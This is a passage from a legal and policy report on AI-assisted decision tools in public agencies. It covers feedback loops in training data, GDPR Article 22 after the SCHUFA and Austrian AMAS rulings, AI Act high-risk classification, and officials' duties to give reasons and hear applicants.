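The developers tested the tool on 208 cases in two municipalities between November 2018 and February 2019. Social workers gave their own score, saw the tool's score and could then change theirs, which they did in 21 per cent of cases. One worker kept a score of 9 for a two-year-old who might be neglected, although the tool gave a 1. Another gave a 16-year-old reported for a crime a 4, saw the tool's score of 10 and raised the score to 8. If a worker then starts a preventive measure because of the higher score, the case is labelled "maltreated" and the prediction counts as correct.

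Hansen and colleagues call this danger self-validation. They could not measure it, because they had no access to the training data and the pilot was too short to include retraining. The pilot shows that the scores influenced workers' ratings, but not that the changed ratings led to different interventions. Other Danish projects cannot provide this evidence either. Ratner and Schrøder studied all four Danish attempts to build algorithms for child protection and found that none was ever fully implemented.

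### Reasons to preserve past decisions

These tools are meant to carry some past outcomes forward. An agency with a duty to treat like cases alike should let old decisions influence new ones, and the Danish Board's past decisions give words such as "necessary" much of their practical meaning. A family can also plan better if the Board decides this year's claim as it decided last year's. The gap in the worked example would be unjust even if it were new, because the two groups' facts are identical.

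Officials without a tool also carry past outcomes forward, because they rely on their own and their colleagues' memories. Someone who learned the job in 2015 may keep applying 2015 practice for years. An agency can quickly delete an outdated decision from a database, but not from an experienced official's memory.

An archive can also reveal a bias that no single official would notice. The agency in the worked example knows about the gap between 60 and 40 per cent only because it kept records of its decisions and somebody compared them.

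Imperfect labels do not always make a tool harmful. Hansen and colleagues advise authorities not to use Decision Support or similarly designed algorithms, and the odd effects of age are a good reason to reject Decision Support itself. But the tool that Grimon and Mills tested in Colorado had encouraging results, even though it also predicted an event, entry into foster care, that depends on the authorities' own decisions. Their trial lasted only 16 months, which is too short to rule out a feedback loop that develops slowly.

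### Remedies in the data

When the law changes, the obvious remedy is to label old cases by date and retire the outdated ones. This works best if someone dates each legal point and not just each case, because the Danish reform made old calculations obsolete but not old rulings on disability. The Dutch immigration service leaves much of this work to the officials who use Case Matcher, but they have to know about a policy change to notice that a decision predates it.

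For prediction models, it may be better to keep the old cases and train on them first. When Ovcharov trained general-purpose models on the three periods in chronological order, they gained 16.5 to 19 points on the newest decisions and lost nothing on the oldest. Training in the reverse order lowered their scores on the newest decisions by 12 to 14 points. Retiring old cases also makes the gap in the worked example shrink faster, from 12.3 points to 6.6 after five rounds. It does not affect the cut-off, because the rates of 90 and 10 per cent are in the new decisions.

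Another option, mentioned earlier for retrieval tools, is to show the closest grant beside the closest refusal. In the worked example, this would take the old rates off the screen. But if the Board has refused 99 of 100 similar claims for good reasons, showing one of each could make officials think a settled practice is evenly divided. Adding the totals would correct that impression but bring back the old rates.

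An agency can also mark which decisions officials made with the tool and record what it displayed. Developers could then leave these decisions out of the training data. This works badly if officials choose when to use the tool, because they may use it mainly for difficult claims, which would leave mostly easy ones in the training data.

With good records, developers can sometimes calculate what officials would have done without the tool. Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough if the tool's influence stays constant. In the example, group A's rate goes from 60 to 58 to 56.4 per cent. The second fall is 0.8 times the first, so the tool's weight is 0.8 and the officials' own rate is (58 − 0.8 × 60) / 0.2 = 50 per cent. But this calculation magnifies small errors. If the weight were already known and the true rate after the first round were 59 per cent instead of 58, the officials'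 own rate would be 55 per cent. The method can also fail if the law or the officials' habits change between rounds.

A more reliable approach is to have officials decide some cases without the tool. Medical researchers have developed this approach for risk scores. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes withholding the score for part of the population and training the next version only on that part. In the worked example, officials would grant 50 per cent of the unassisted claims in both groups, so the updated tool would show 50 per cent for each. The gap would disappear after one update instead of shrinking for years. If the agency chooses the unassisted cases at random, it can also compare them with the others to find out whether the tool helps, as *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) notes.

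The main drawback is that some people don't get the benefit of the tool, if it has one. The unassisted sample must also be large enough. With 400 unassisted claims from each group, chance could produce a gap of about 7 points. If the Danish Board set aside one in ten of its yearly section 41 complaints, it would have only about 80. If these came equally from two groups, chance could produce a gap of 22 points, larger than the one the agency wants to remove.

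Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses a system that approves the eligibility of routine visitor visa applications and never recommends a refusal. Its rules come partly from patterns in old decisions. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), the department sends a percentage of the applications chosen for automatic approval to an officer for full review instead. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* adds that staff routinely check whether the tools' results are consistent with those of full human review. These checks can reveal applications that the system approves too easily. They are less useful for finding people whom the system wrongly treats as complex, and they cannot detect a bias that the officers share with the old decisions.

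Unassisted decisions are also only as good as the officials who make them, and they don't show what happened to the people those officials refused. An agency could instead ask a separate panel to assess a random sample of files, including refusals that nobody appealed, without seeing the original decision or the tool's advice. This would help because, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains, there is no loop through the model if cases and labels enter the training data independently of the decision. The panel would also catch some of the mistakes that appeals miss. It would be expensive, and its members would often disagree, as the Dutch caseworkers who read the Chechen file did.

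The cut-off would still be unsafe. If the unassisted claims showed an approval rate of exactly 50 per cent for both groups, the tool would recommend refusing everyone, since neither rate exceeds 50. If chance made the rates 51 and 49 per cent, the tool would again produce rates of 90 and 10. To prevent this, the agency would have to change what the tool displays.

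## When advice counts as an automated decision in law

An agency that changes what its tool displays may also change the tool's legal status. Two European Union laws regulate some uses of software more strictly than ordinary advice. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions about people. The AI Act of 2024 imposes requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, including many that public agencies use to assess applications. The two laws use different criteria, so a tool can be lawful under the GDPR because an official really makes the decision, and still be high-risk under the AI Act.

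### "Based solely on"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to be spared any decision "based solely on" automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit or a residence permit has such effects. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a ban that applies even if the person never invokes it. The ban does not apply if the person has explicitly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract with them, or EU or national law authorises it.

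A public agency can seldom rely on a contract, or on the consent of people who need its help, so it normally needs an authorising law. That law must contain safeguards, including at least the right to have a person intervene, to give one's own point of view and to contest the decision.

The word "solely", read literally, makes Article 22 easy to avoid. An agency could let software decide every claim, employ someone to click "confirm", and argue that no decision was based solely on the software.

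### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice made this kind of argument much harder on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sends it to banks, which decide whether to lend. On the narrow view, SCHUFA only prepares a decision that the bank makes. The Court rejected this view. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), quotes its reasoning at length. The Court applied the conditions of Article 22 to the score itself:

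1. There must be a decision. The Court held that this word is broad enough to cover the calculation of a probability.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring met this condition because it was profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person.
3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The score had one because the banks drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

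Under this reasoning, the decision is the score itself, which no employee helped to calculate, so the bank employee's involvement no longer prevents the decision from counting as "solely" automated. The employee's use of the score matters only as evidence of how much effect the score has.

The Court's main reason was that the narrow view would leave a gap in people's protection. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank usually could not explain it.

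The judgment leaves open how strong the influence has to be. A score that determines the outcome of almost every case is well above the threshold, but it is unclear whether one that determines two in three is above it.

### The Austrian jobseeker score

The leading case about a public agency began before SCHUFA. In 2016 the Austrian public employment service, the AMS, started to develop the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System, known as AMAS. The program estimated the probability that a jobseeker would be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period. It used ten kinds of information:

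- age group, gender and group of countries
- education, occupation and previous career
- health impairments and duties to care for others
- the regional labour market and the length of time the person had been registered with the AMS

The estimate placed each jobseeker in a group with high, medium or low chances. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people with high chances would get help to find a job quickly, and those with medium chances would get intensive support from the full range of services. People with low chances could still use 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures, but not expensive specialist training, so the group could make a large difference to someone who wanted to retrain.

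The estimate left out motivation, debt, addiction and housing, and recorded education on only three levels. Advisers were supposed to use it as the starting point for a conversation with the jobseeker. If the jobseeker disagreed with the adviser's assessment, the adviser had to record the disagreement. The ministry, BMASGK, promised in its leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019) that the adviser would always make the final decision about the jobseeker's group.

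In August 2020 Austria's Data Protection Authority banned the use of AMAS from 1 January 2021, the day it was to become compulsory, unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority argued that the law on the employment service did not clearly authorise profiling. It also considered AMAS an automated decision under Article 22. Advisers made the final decision only because of internal instructions, which in the authority's view did not bind the AMS and which nobody outside could review. Consultations were also getting shorter, so advisers might routinely adopt the computer's estimate.

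The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban that December. It held that Article 22 covered only decisions without any human intervention, and that the instructions clearly left the decision to the advisers. It treated the possibility that advisers could follow the estimate unthinkingly as a separate question about how the AMS enforced its rules.

The Data Protection Authority appealed, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the SCHUFA judgment before ruling on 21 December 2023. It agreed with the AMS that the statute described the service's tasks clearly enough to permit the processing of jobseekers' data, including health data, but this did not settle the issue under Article 22. If the estimate largely determined a jobseeker's group, and this significantly affected the person, the estimate was itself an automated decision. The adviser's formal power to make the final decision did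 not change that, just as the bank's power to grant a loan had not in SCHUFA.

The lower court had found that training and instructions would keep advisers from accepting the estimate without question. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof replied that this might show advisers did not rely on AMAS alone, but that AMAS could still be the decisive factor. It sent the case back because the lower court had not established which other factors advisers considered and how much weight they gave them. If AMAS was an automated decision, it would need a specific legal basis, and the statute on the employment service evidently contained none.

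The comparison with SCHUFA is imperfect because the Court of Justice was concerned about a gap between the company that calculates a score and the company that uses it. The AMS did both, so it could have explained the estimate to any jobseeker who asked. But people who lose access to training because of a score are no better off when the office that refuses them also calculated it, and agencies could easily evade a rule that covered only scores bought from outside.

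### The evidence that decided the case

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, this time after examining how advisers were supposed to work with the estimate. As PPC Land reports, the court relied on several facts:

- Advisers always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing his or her chances.
- Their training covered what the estimate left out, such as motivation, debt and the details of a person's qualifications.
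- They had the authority, and in some cases the duty, to correct the estimate, and the program could not overwrite their corrections.
- They could see a detailed explanation of each classification and ask a designated colleague to check whether it was plausible.
- The AMS monitored corrections, so it could step in if advisers routinely accepted the computer's estimate.
- Each office had an ombudsperson for complaints.

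The court concluded that the advisers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". The Data Protection Authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a computer's recommendations, but the court saw no indication that AMS advisers would treat the estimate as decisive.

The list is good evidence that advisers could reach a different result, but weaker evidence of how often they would have done so. Staff in the Polish job centres mentioned earlier rarely used a similar power. The decision in SCHUFA depended on what banks did in almost all cases, whereas the reported reasons in the AMAS case mostly concern instructions, training and safeguards. The court may have had little choice but to rely on these, since the AMS had never introduced the system nationwide and had deleted its data years earlier.

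One detail in the service's own papers also points the other way. According to an AMS note on talking to clients, the guidance for advisers distinguished between chances calculated by the computer and chances set by the adviser. But according to training slides by the AMS (2020), that year's performance targets used only the computer's values, and the target for effective training covered only the middle group. So if an adviser moved someone from the low group to the middle group and arranged a course, the course would apparently not have counted towards the target. This shows that an agency can leave advisers free to disagree with an estimate but give them little reason to do so, though it does not show that advisers followed the estimates.

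The ruling came too late to save AMAS. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the ban had also covered storing the data, so in the autumn of 2020 the AMS deleted everything it had developed, losing nearly all of its investment of about 2.5 million euros. The head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, said that the service would not revive the project and that today one would probably use AI instead of the regression calculations used then. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court allowed no further ordinary appeal, but the Data Protection Authority could still try an extraordinary one.

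### A real decision, not a possible one

In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof restated the test in a case about a private credit agency. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. Two years later he asked the agency what data it held about him, and the dispute was over whether it also had to explain the logic of an automated decision. The lower court ruled that it did, because customers who buy such scores generally treat them as a decisive factor.

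The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned this. A score counts as an automated decision only if it played a decisive role in an actual decision that had legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The mere possibility of such a decision is not enough. The lower court had not established that the company had decided anything about this man, such as refusing to let him pay by invoice, so nobody could say whether the score had influenced a decision.

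People who apply to a public agency can easily meet part of this test, since the agency will send them a decision. They will find it harder to show that a tool influenced the decision. They may not even know that the agency used one, and some of the evidence that could prove its influence is in the information they would be requesting. Much will depend on how far data protection authorities and courts investigate the tool's influence themselves.

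### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems by their purpose. Its Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and helping authorities examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. An agency may still use a high-risk system, but the provider and the agency must meet requirements such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

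Since oversight is one of the requirements, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, state that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose and so does not affect whether the system falls within Annex III. It can only help to show that the system performs one of the limited tasks that Article 6(3) exempts.

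Article 6(3) contains four exemptions, and a system needs to meet only one of them. The Commission's examples show how narrow they are.

| Exempt task | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting visa documents into fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging errors or contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different result |
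| Detecting patterns in decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| Preparing for an assessment | Pointing the official to relevant laws and guidelines | Recommending a result or evaluating the particular case |

The exemption for detecting patterns allows software the largest role, because the software may lead an official to reconsider a finished assessment. But the European Commission sets three limits. The official must have completed the assessment before the system compares it with earlier decisions. The system may not derive criteria from those decisions and propose a new assessment. And nobody may replace the original assessment without a proper human review of both the evidence and the discrepancy. The system should therefore explain how the assessment differs from earlier decisions, not just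 flag the difference.

None of the exemptions is available for a system that profiles people, even if those people are officials. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for unusual recruitment decisions but loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. An agency comparing its officials' grant rates would face a similar risk if its tool used the officials' traits to explain the differences.

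AMAS shows how far the AI Act and Article 22 differ. The Austrian courts spent five years considering how much freedom advisers had, which would hardly matter under the AI Act. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof had no doubt that AMAS carried out profiling, so the system would be high-risk if its purpose fell within Annex III, however often advisers corrected it.

The provider decides whether a system qualifies for an exemption, subject to supervision by the authorities. It must still register an exempt system in an EU database but now has to supply less information, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The Commission also wants to stop providers from splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, so it would assess several components as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person.

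The European Commission may change the examples in its draft after the consultation. It acknowledges that even a final version would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

The requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for systems in Annex III on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed this to 2 December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems and were still working on the rest, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with later updates.

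The new rules will generally cover a system already in use on 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. But if the system is intended for public authorities, the provider and the agency must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. An agency that introduced an asylum tool in November 2027 and left it unchanged could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before it had to meet the requirements.

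### Four tools under both tests

Applying these rules to the tools described in earlier sections is partly a matter of judgment, so the following analysis is not settled law. It assumes that an agency in the EU uses each tool on benefit or asylum claims.

| Tool | Automated decision under Article 22? | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Case finder | Unlikely if officials read the cases | Probably not for a keyword search; doubtful if it matches whole files |
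| Outcome score | Yes, if officials draw strongly on it | Almost certainly |
| Draft checker | Unlikely | Probably not if it only checks finished work |
| Summariser | Unlikely, unless officials rely on the summary instead of the file | Probably, if it summarises an applicant's file |

A case finder leaves a lot for the official to do, so its ranking would rarely count as a decision. It could count as one if officials simply adopted the outcome of the closest match. Under the AI Act, searching is a standard example of a preparatory task. The Dutch Case Matcher, where officials type in their own keywords, fits this description well, and a simple keyword search may not meet the legal definition of an AI system. The Danish prototype is harder to classify because it analysed the new applicant's file, which the Commission's example of a preparatory tool does not do. The argument for an exemption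 would be weaker still if the tool also showed how the closest cases ended.

An outcome score is the tool most like SCHUFA's. It is high-risk under the AI Act because it evaluates the particular case, which rules out the exemption for preparatory tasks. It will usually also involve profiling, since it makes a prediction from facts about the applicant's health, work or credibility.

It is less certain whether Article 22 applies, because that depends on how strongly officials draw on the score, and their rate of agreement with it is not enough to show this. Suppose officials grant 90 per cent of claims with a high score and 20 per cent of those with a low one. If they would have granted 85 and 25 per cent of the same claims without seeing the score, it has changed few results. If they would have granted 60 and 50 per cent, it accounts for most of the difference. The rate of agreement is the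 same in both cases, but the argument for calling the score a decision is much stronger in the second. An agency could get this evidence from a random sample of unassisted decisions, as described earlier. The Court of Justice did not require such a comparison in SCHUFA, so an agency whose officials agree with the score very often may still have to argue that the score is not a decision.

A draft checker such as the American program Insight does not propose an outcome, so it is unlikely to make a decision in the sense of Article 22. The AI Act has an exemption for improving finished human work, and one of the Commission's examples is software that flags errors and contradictions in such work. But Insight's users often run it on a draft that the judge has not yet approved, so it is debatable whether the work is finished. The Commission also thinks that an improvement should not change anyone's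 rights or legal position, but a useful flag sometimes leads to such a change. Correcting the wrong age category in the earlier example could turn a grant into a refusal. The sensible reading is that the software only points out the mistake and the official changes the outcome. A stricter reading would exempt only checkers whose flags never led to a change in someone's rights or legal position.

Both laws fit the summariser badly because neither the GDPR nor the AI Act deals specifically with omissions. A summary of an asylum interview contains no score and no recommendation. It is hardly a decision if the official also reads the transcript, but if the official reads only the summary and it omits a decisive fact, automated processing may have determined the result. Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated processing in general and not just profiling, so a court could extend the SCHUFA reasoning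 to such a case. That would be a considerable extension, because the banks in SCHUFA acted on a score that was at least presented as an answer to their question.

A summariser has to select the facts that seem important, which resembles labelling material as "useful" or "less useful". The European Commission does not accept such labelling as a narrow procedural task under the AI Act. The summary also shapes the official's first view of the case, so it is hard to argue that its possible impact is "very low", the standard for preparatory tasks. A tool that only searches general policy documents has a better claim to the exemption, if it does not apply the policy to the applicant.

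If a provider advertises a general-purpose assistant for every kind of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the assistant's purpose. If the provider does exclude them and an agency uses the assistant on asylum files anyway, the agency may take on the provider's legal duties. The Dutch immigration service should consider this if it moves ChatIND from summarising files in a trial to helping with decisions.

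### British, Canadian and American thresholds

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act as enacted, a decision is based solely on automated processing if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also replaces the general ban on such decisions with permission subject to safeguards, though stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as data about health and religion, which is common in asylum and disability files.

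The British test starts from what the person contributed, while SCHUFA starts from the influence of the score. The two tests will often give the same result, but they could differ if an official studies the file carefully and still nearly always follows the score. Under the British test the official's involvement looks meaningful, but a court applying SCHUFA might still hold that the score is the decision.

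Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that support an official's decision as well as systems that replace the official, so it largely avoids the question of when advice counts as an automated decision. A department cannot escape the directive by adding a reviewer. The department's duties depend on how serious the effects could be, and at the highest levels of impact a person must make the final decision. This approach is simpler to apply to a visa tool like the immigration department's, because nobody has to prove how much an officer relied on the tool before the safeguards apply.

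In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget defines AI used by federal agencies as "high-impact" if its output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. This test is easier to meet than "solely", since an official can have other reasons too, but it still excludes minor aids. Insight's flags probably wouldn't meet it. A probability of winning probably would if judges used it to decide disability claims. The Social Security Administration instead used such a probability to order its queue, so it was a principal basis for how long people waited but not for whether they received a benefit. Whether that use is high-impact depends on how seriously the wait affects claimants, and the effect can be very serious for those with no other income.

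## What the law still requires of the official who decides

An agency can use a tool in a way that falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR and still decide a claim unlawfully. Suppose an official skims a file, sees that colleagues refused nearly all the similar claims, and refuses this one too. A court might find that the software did not make the decision, but could still overturn it because the official exercised no judgment. Under duties much older than machine learning, officials must not fetter their discretion, must weigh what is relevant and ignore what is not, must often give reasons, and must let people respond to what counts against them. The details vary between countries, and courts usually demand more when the person has more to lose.

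### Following and departing from a practice

The leading English case on fettering is British Oxygen v Board of Trade (1970) (also cited as British Oxygen v Minister of Technology). A statute allowed the Board to pay grants towards new industrial equipment, and its policy was to pay nothing for items that cost less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The House of Lords rejected the company's argument that the Board could not lawfully bind itself to such a rule. Lord Reid said that an authority with many similar applications may adopt a policy precise enough to be called a rule, provided it is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say".

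By the same reasoning, an official may start from a tool's recommendation and follow it in most cases, but acts unlawfully if they would follow it whatever the applicant said. Someone at the Board had chosen the £25 limit and could explain it, whereas a tool's recommendation may rest on a pattern in old decisions that nobody chose. Applicants can then find it hard to know what they need to argue against.

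In Vavilov (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada restated how judges should review administrative decisions. The Registrar of Citizenship had cancelled the citizenship certificate of Alexander Vavilov, who was born in Toronto to a couple later found to be Russian spies, and the Court held that the cancellation was unreasonable. Earlier decisions do not bind officials as precedents bind courts, but an agency that departs from a longstanding practice or from its own established authority must explain why in its reasons.

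The two judgments are compatible, since an official can know the usual practice and still listen to an argument for an exception. But they can make departing from a practice more work than following it, because a departure may take a paragraph to explain instead of a sentence. A tool that displays the practice in every case gives officials more departures to explain. It is also unclear whether Vavilov applies to a pattern that nobody at the agency knew about until software found it.

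In Vavilov, the Registrar's letter contained little reasoning, so the Court examined the analyst's report on which she had relied. If an official simply adopts a tool's output, a court may have only that output to examine, and an output such as a score of 8 out of 10 contains no reasoning.

### Forty-six refusals out of fifty

Suppose a family asks for a cargo bike for their disabled daughter, under a rule that covers "necessary" expenses. A tool finds the 50 most similar claims and shows that officials refused 46 of them.

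The official may infer that the agency usually refuses claims described in this way and that a grant may need some explanation. The official may not infer that this claim has a 92 per cent chance of being unfounded. The tool chose the 50 claims by their wording, and some of the old decisions may be wrong or out of date. The official therefore has to find out why colleagues refused them. Suppose the files show this:

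| Facts of the earlier claim | Refused | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| The family could make the same trips by car | 31 | 0 |
| No car, but no evidence that a pushchair was unsuitable | 9 | 0 |
| No car, decided under a test that has since changed | 5 | 0 |
| No car, and evidence that a pushchair was unsuitable | 1 | 4 |

This family has no car, and a physiotherapist has written that the girl cannot sit safely in a pushchair. Officials granted four of the five earlier claims with both features. The closest precedents now favour a grant, although five decisions are too few to prove a settled practice. The official must still read the physiotherapist's letter, judge whether it is convincing and consider anything else the parents say.

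The car and the letter are relevant because they bear on whether the bike is necessary. The family's municipality is irrelevant, but a similarity score can depend on it, as one did in the first Danish test. The number 46 is relevant to the agency's duty to treat like cases alike, but it is not evidence about this girl. Few officials have time to read 50 files, and one who reads only eight should rely on what those eight show, not on the total.

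### Reasons for the decision

"We refused 46 of 50 similar claims" would be a poor reason for refusing this one. It does not apply the legal test to the girl's circumstances, and the family could not tell what evidence might change the result. If the family did have a car, an official who followed the pattern could write:

> We can pay for a cargo bike only if your daughter's disability makes it necessary. We usually refuse if the family can make the same trips by car. You have a car, and you said in your application that she travels in it without difficulty. You also said cycling would give her more fresh air. We have considered this, but you can drive her to the park and the woods, so the bike is not necessary.

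For the family without a car, the official could explain a grant like this:

> We usually refuse to pay for a cargo bike because most families can use a car or a pushchair instead. You have no car, and the physiotherapist's letter explains why your daughter cannot sit safely in a pushchair. We accept this evidence and therefore find that the bike is necessary.

The second letter departs from the overall pattern but is consistent with the reasons behind it. A grant to a family with a car would be harder to justify if the official made it because they had come to think the 31 refusals in the first row were wrong. Under Vavilov, the official would have to acknowledge the agency's usual view in the letter and explain why they no longer accept it. The agency might reasonably want to decide such a change centrally, since otherwise the result would depend on which official got the file.

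Reasons also have to be true. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports on Horvath v. Canada, which the Federal Court decided on 3 November 2026. A division of Canada's refugee board had taken away a man's refugee status after learning that a Hungarian court had convicted him of harassing his former partner. Its decision quoted a nonexistent Federal Court ruling that harassment was a "serious" crime. The judge said that forgetting the citation for a real ruling would not have mattered, but this quotation did because it appeared to settle the main question in the case. The judge found several other errors and sent the case back.

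The man's lawyer blames carelessness and does not think the board member used AI. The board tells its members not to use AI for their decisions. But the judgment matters for officials who do use AI, because the error undermined the decision even though nobody knew where the quotation came from. An official who copies a passage from a retrieved case or a chatbot's answer should therefore check any authority the result depends on.

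### A chance to answer

In Doody (1993), the House of Lords considered what the Home Secretary had to tell prisoners serving life sentences before setting their minimum terms. Lord Mustill said that fairness will very often require telling a person "the gist of the case which he has to answer". In the cargo-bike example, an official who plans to refuse because a pushchair would do should tell the parents that reason, so that they can send the physiotherapist's letter. Telling them the figure of 46 refusals would help them less. But if a score itself counted against them, they would need to know the score and the facts behind it, in case any of those facts were wrong.

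The case of the Moroccan woman whose refusal letter cited a country note that nobody could find also raises this issue. According to The Law Platform, the Home Office later produced a different, unpublished note that it had not disclosed during the proceedings. This note did not call Morocco generally safe for women at risk of forced marriage or domestic violence. It described child marriage as widespread and marital rape as not explicitly a crime under Moroccan law. The woman therefore had to answer a note that apparently never existed, without having seen a real one that partly supported her. The judge compared the use of the missing note to relying on "bogus evidence". Her appeal was still pending in July 2026.

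### A secret score at sentencing

The best-known American judgment on advisory scores is State v. Loomis (2016), a criminal case. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to trying to flee from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the sentencing judge included three high scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret.

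The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the program's inputs and see its scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the same sentence. But it ruled that in later cases judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The scores also may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

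The court also required written warnings in any report that contains the scores. They must state that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether the program rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. They must also state that nobody had yet validated the program for Wisconsin's population.

A comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017) argued that such warnings would change little, because they do not show how serious the criticisms are, most judges cannot assess the program themselves, and judges are under pressure to use such tools. The objection is strong, since a judge who learns that a score may be biased still does not know whether to discount it slightly or ignore it. The Los Angeles experiment also gives little reason for optimism, because its caseworkers had almost no idea how accurate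 their chatbots were. But the experiment did not test warnings, and a warning with a specific error rate might work better than a general one.

The duty to give independent reasons is more useful, because an appeal court can examine them. But a judge can list a defendant's criminal record and the seriousness of the offence without knowing whether those factors would have led to the same sentence if the score had been low.

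### The opinion on the Home Office tools

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (March 2026), a legal opinion commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group, applies British administrative law to the Home Office's interview summariser and policy search tool. The barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson wrote it, relying on published information.

They do not accuse officials of fettering their discretion, because on the available evidence officials still use their own judgment. They also see no breach of the duty to weigh relevant matters if an official properly considers all the original material. The risk arises when an official relies on a summary and neglects the transcript. If the summary leaves out the opposition leaflets from the earlier example and the official never reads about them, the official has failed to consider a relevant fact, even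 though the software processed it. If the summary instead contains a false statement, the decision may rest on a material error of fact.

Other arguments concern the department. Under the Tameside duty, a public body must take reasonable steps to inform itself before it decides. The barristers argue that before adopting the tools, the Home Office had to measure their errors, bias and effect on the quality of decisions, and consider alternatives, and that it had to keep monitoring the tools afterwards. This argument could succeed even if no applicant could prove that an official had relied on a bad summary. The pilots met part of the duty, but they were small, and the Home Office later stopped testing policy search.

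Open Rights Group's barristers conclude that fairness entitles applicants to know that the Home Office uses AI in their cases, and how, and to see the summaries. They consider the Home Office's current failure to tell applicants likely to be unlawful. The argument is strongest for interview summaries, because applicants supplied the information and are well placed to correct it. The barristers also rely on people's rights under data protection law to see and correct their personal data. That law has an exemption for immigration control, but it applies only if disclosure would be likely to prejudice that control, and the barristers cannot foresee how it would.

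The Home Office could reply that officials do not normally show applicants their working notes, and that an applicant who can correct the transcript does not need to correct a summary of it. Whether this is a good answer depends on how carefully officials read the transcript, which nobody has measured.

Ministers have replied in general terms that people decide all claims. In April Norris said that officials must read all the evidence, which answers one of the opinion's criticisms, that no clear guidance required this. But he also told Parliament that the policy search tool had no standard operating procedure, although staff had been trained on it. He said the Home Office had not decided whether to publish its data protection assessments. By October it had disclosed them only in redacted form, according to Open Rights Group. That month a spokesperson, quoted by Bot Mutiny, repeated that the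 tools "cannot be used in isolation". None of these replies explains why applicants should not know about the tools.

Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office has also confirmed that it did not follow the government's AI Playbook. The barristers doubt that the Playbook as a whole is legally binding, but they expect courts to take it into account when deciding what was reasonable or fair.

According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*, Open Rights Group believes the opinion could lead to challenges by applicants. No court appears to have ruled on either tool. Nothing links the missing note in the Moroccan case to the summariser or the search tool. Individual appeals may not lead to a ruling on the tools either, because a tribunal that hears the evidence afresh can correct an official's mistake without deciding whether the summary behind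 it was lawful.

### German and Italian limits

Some legislatures limit automation by statute. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an agency issue a fully automated decision only if another law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of judgment".

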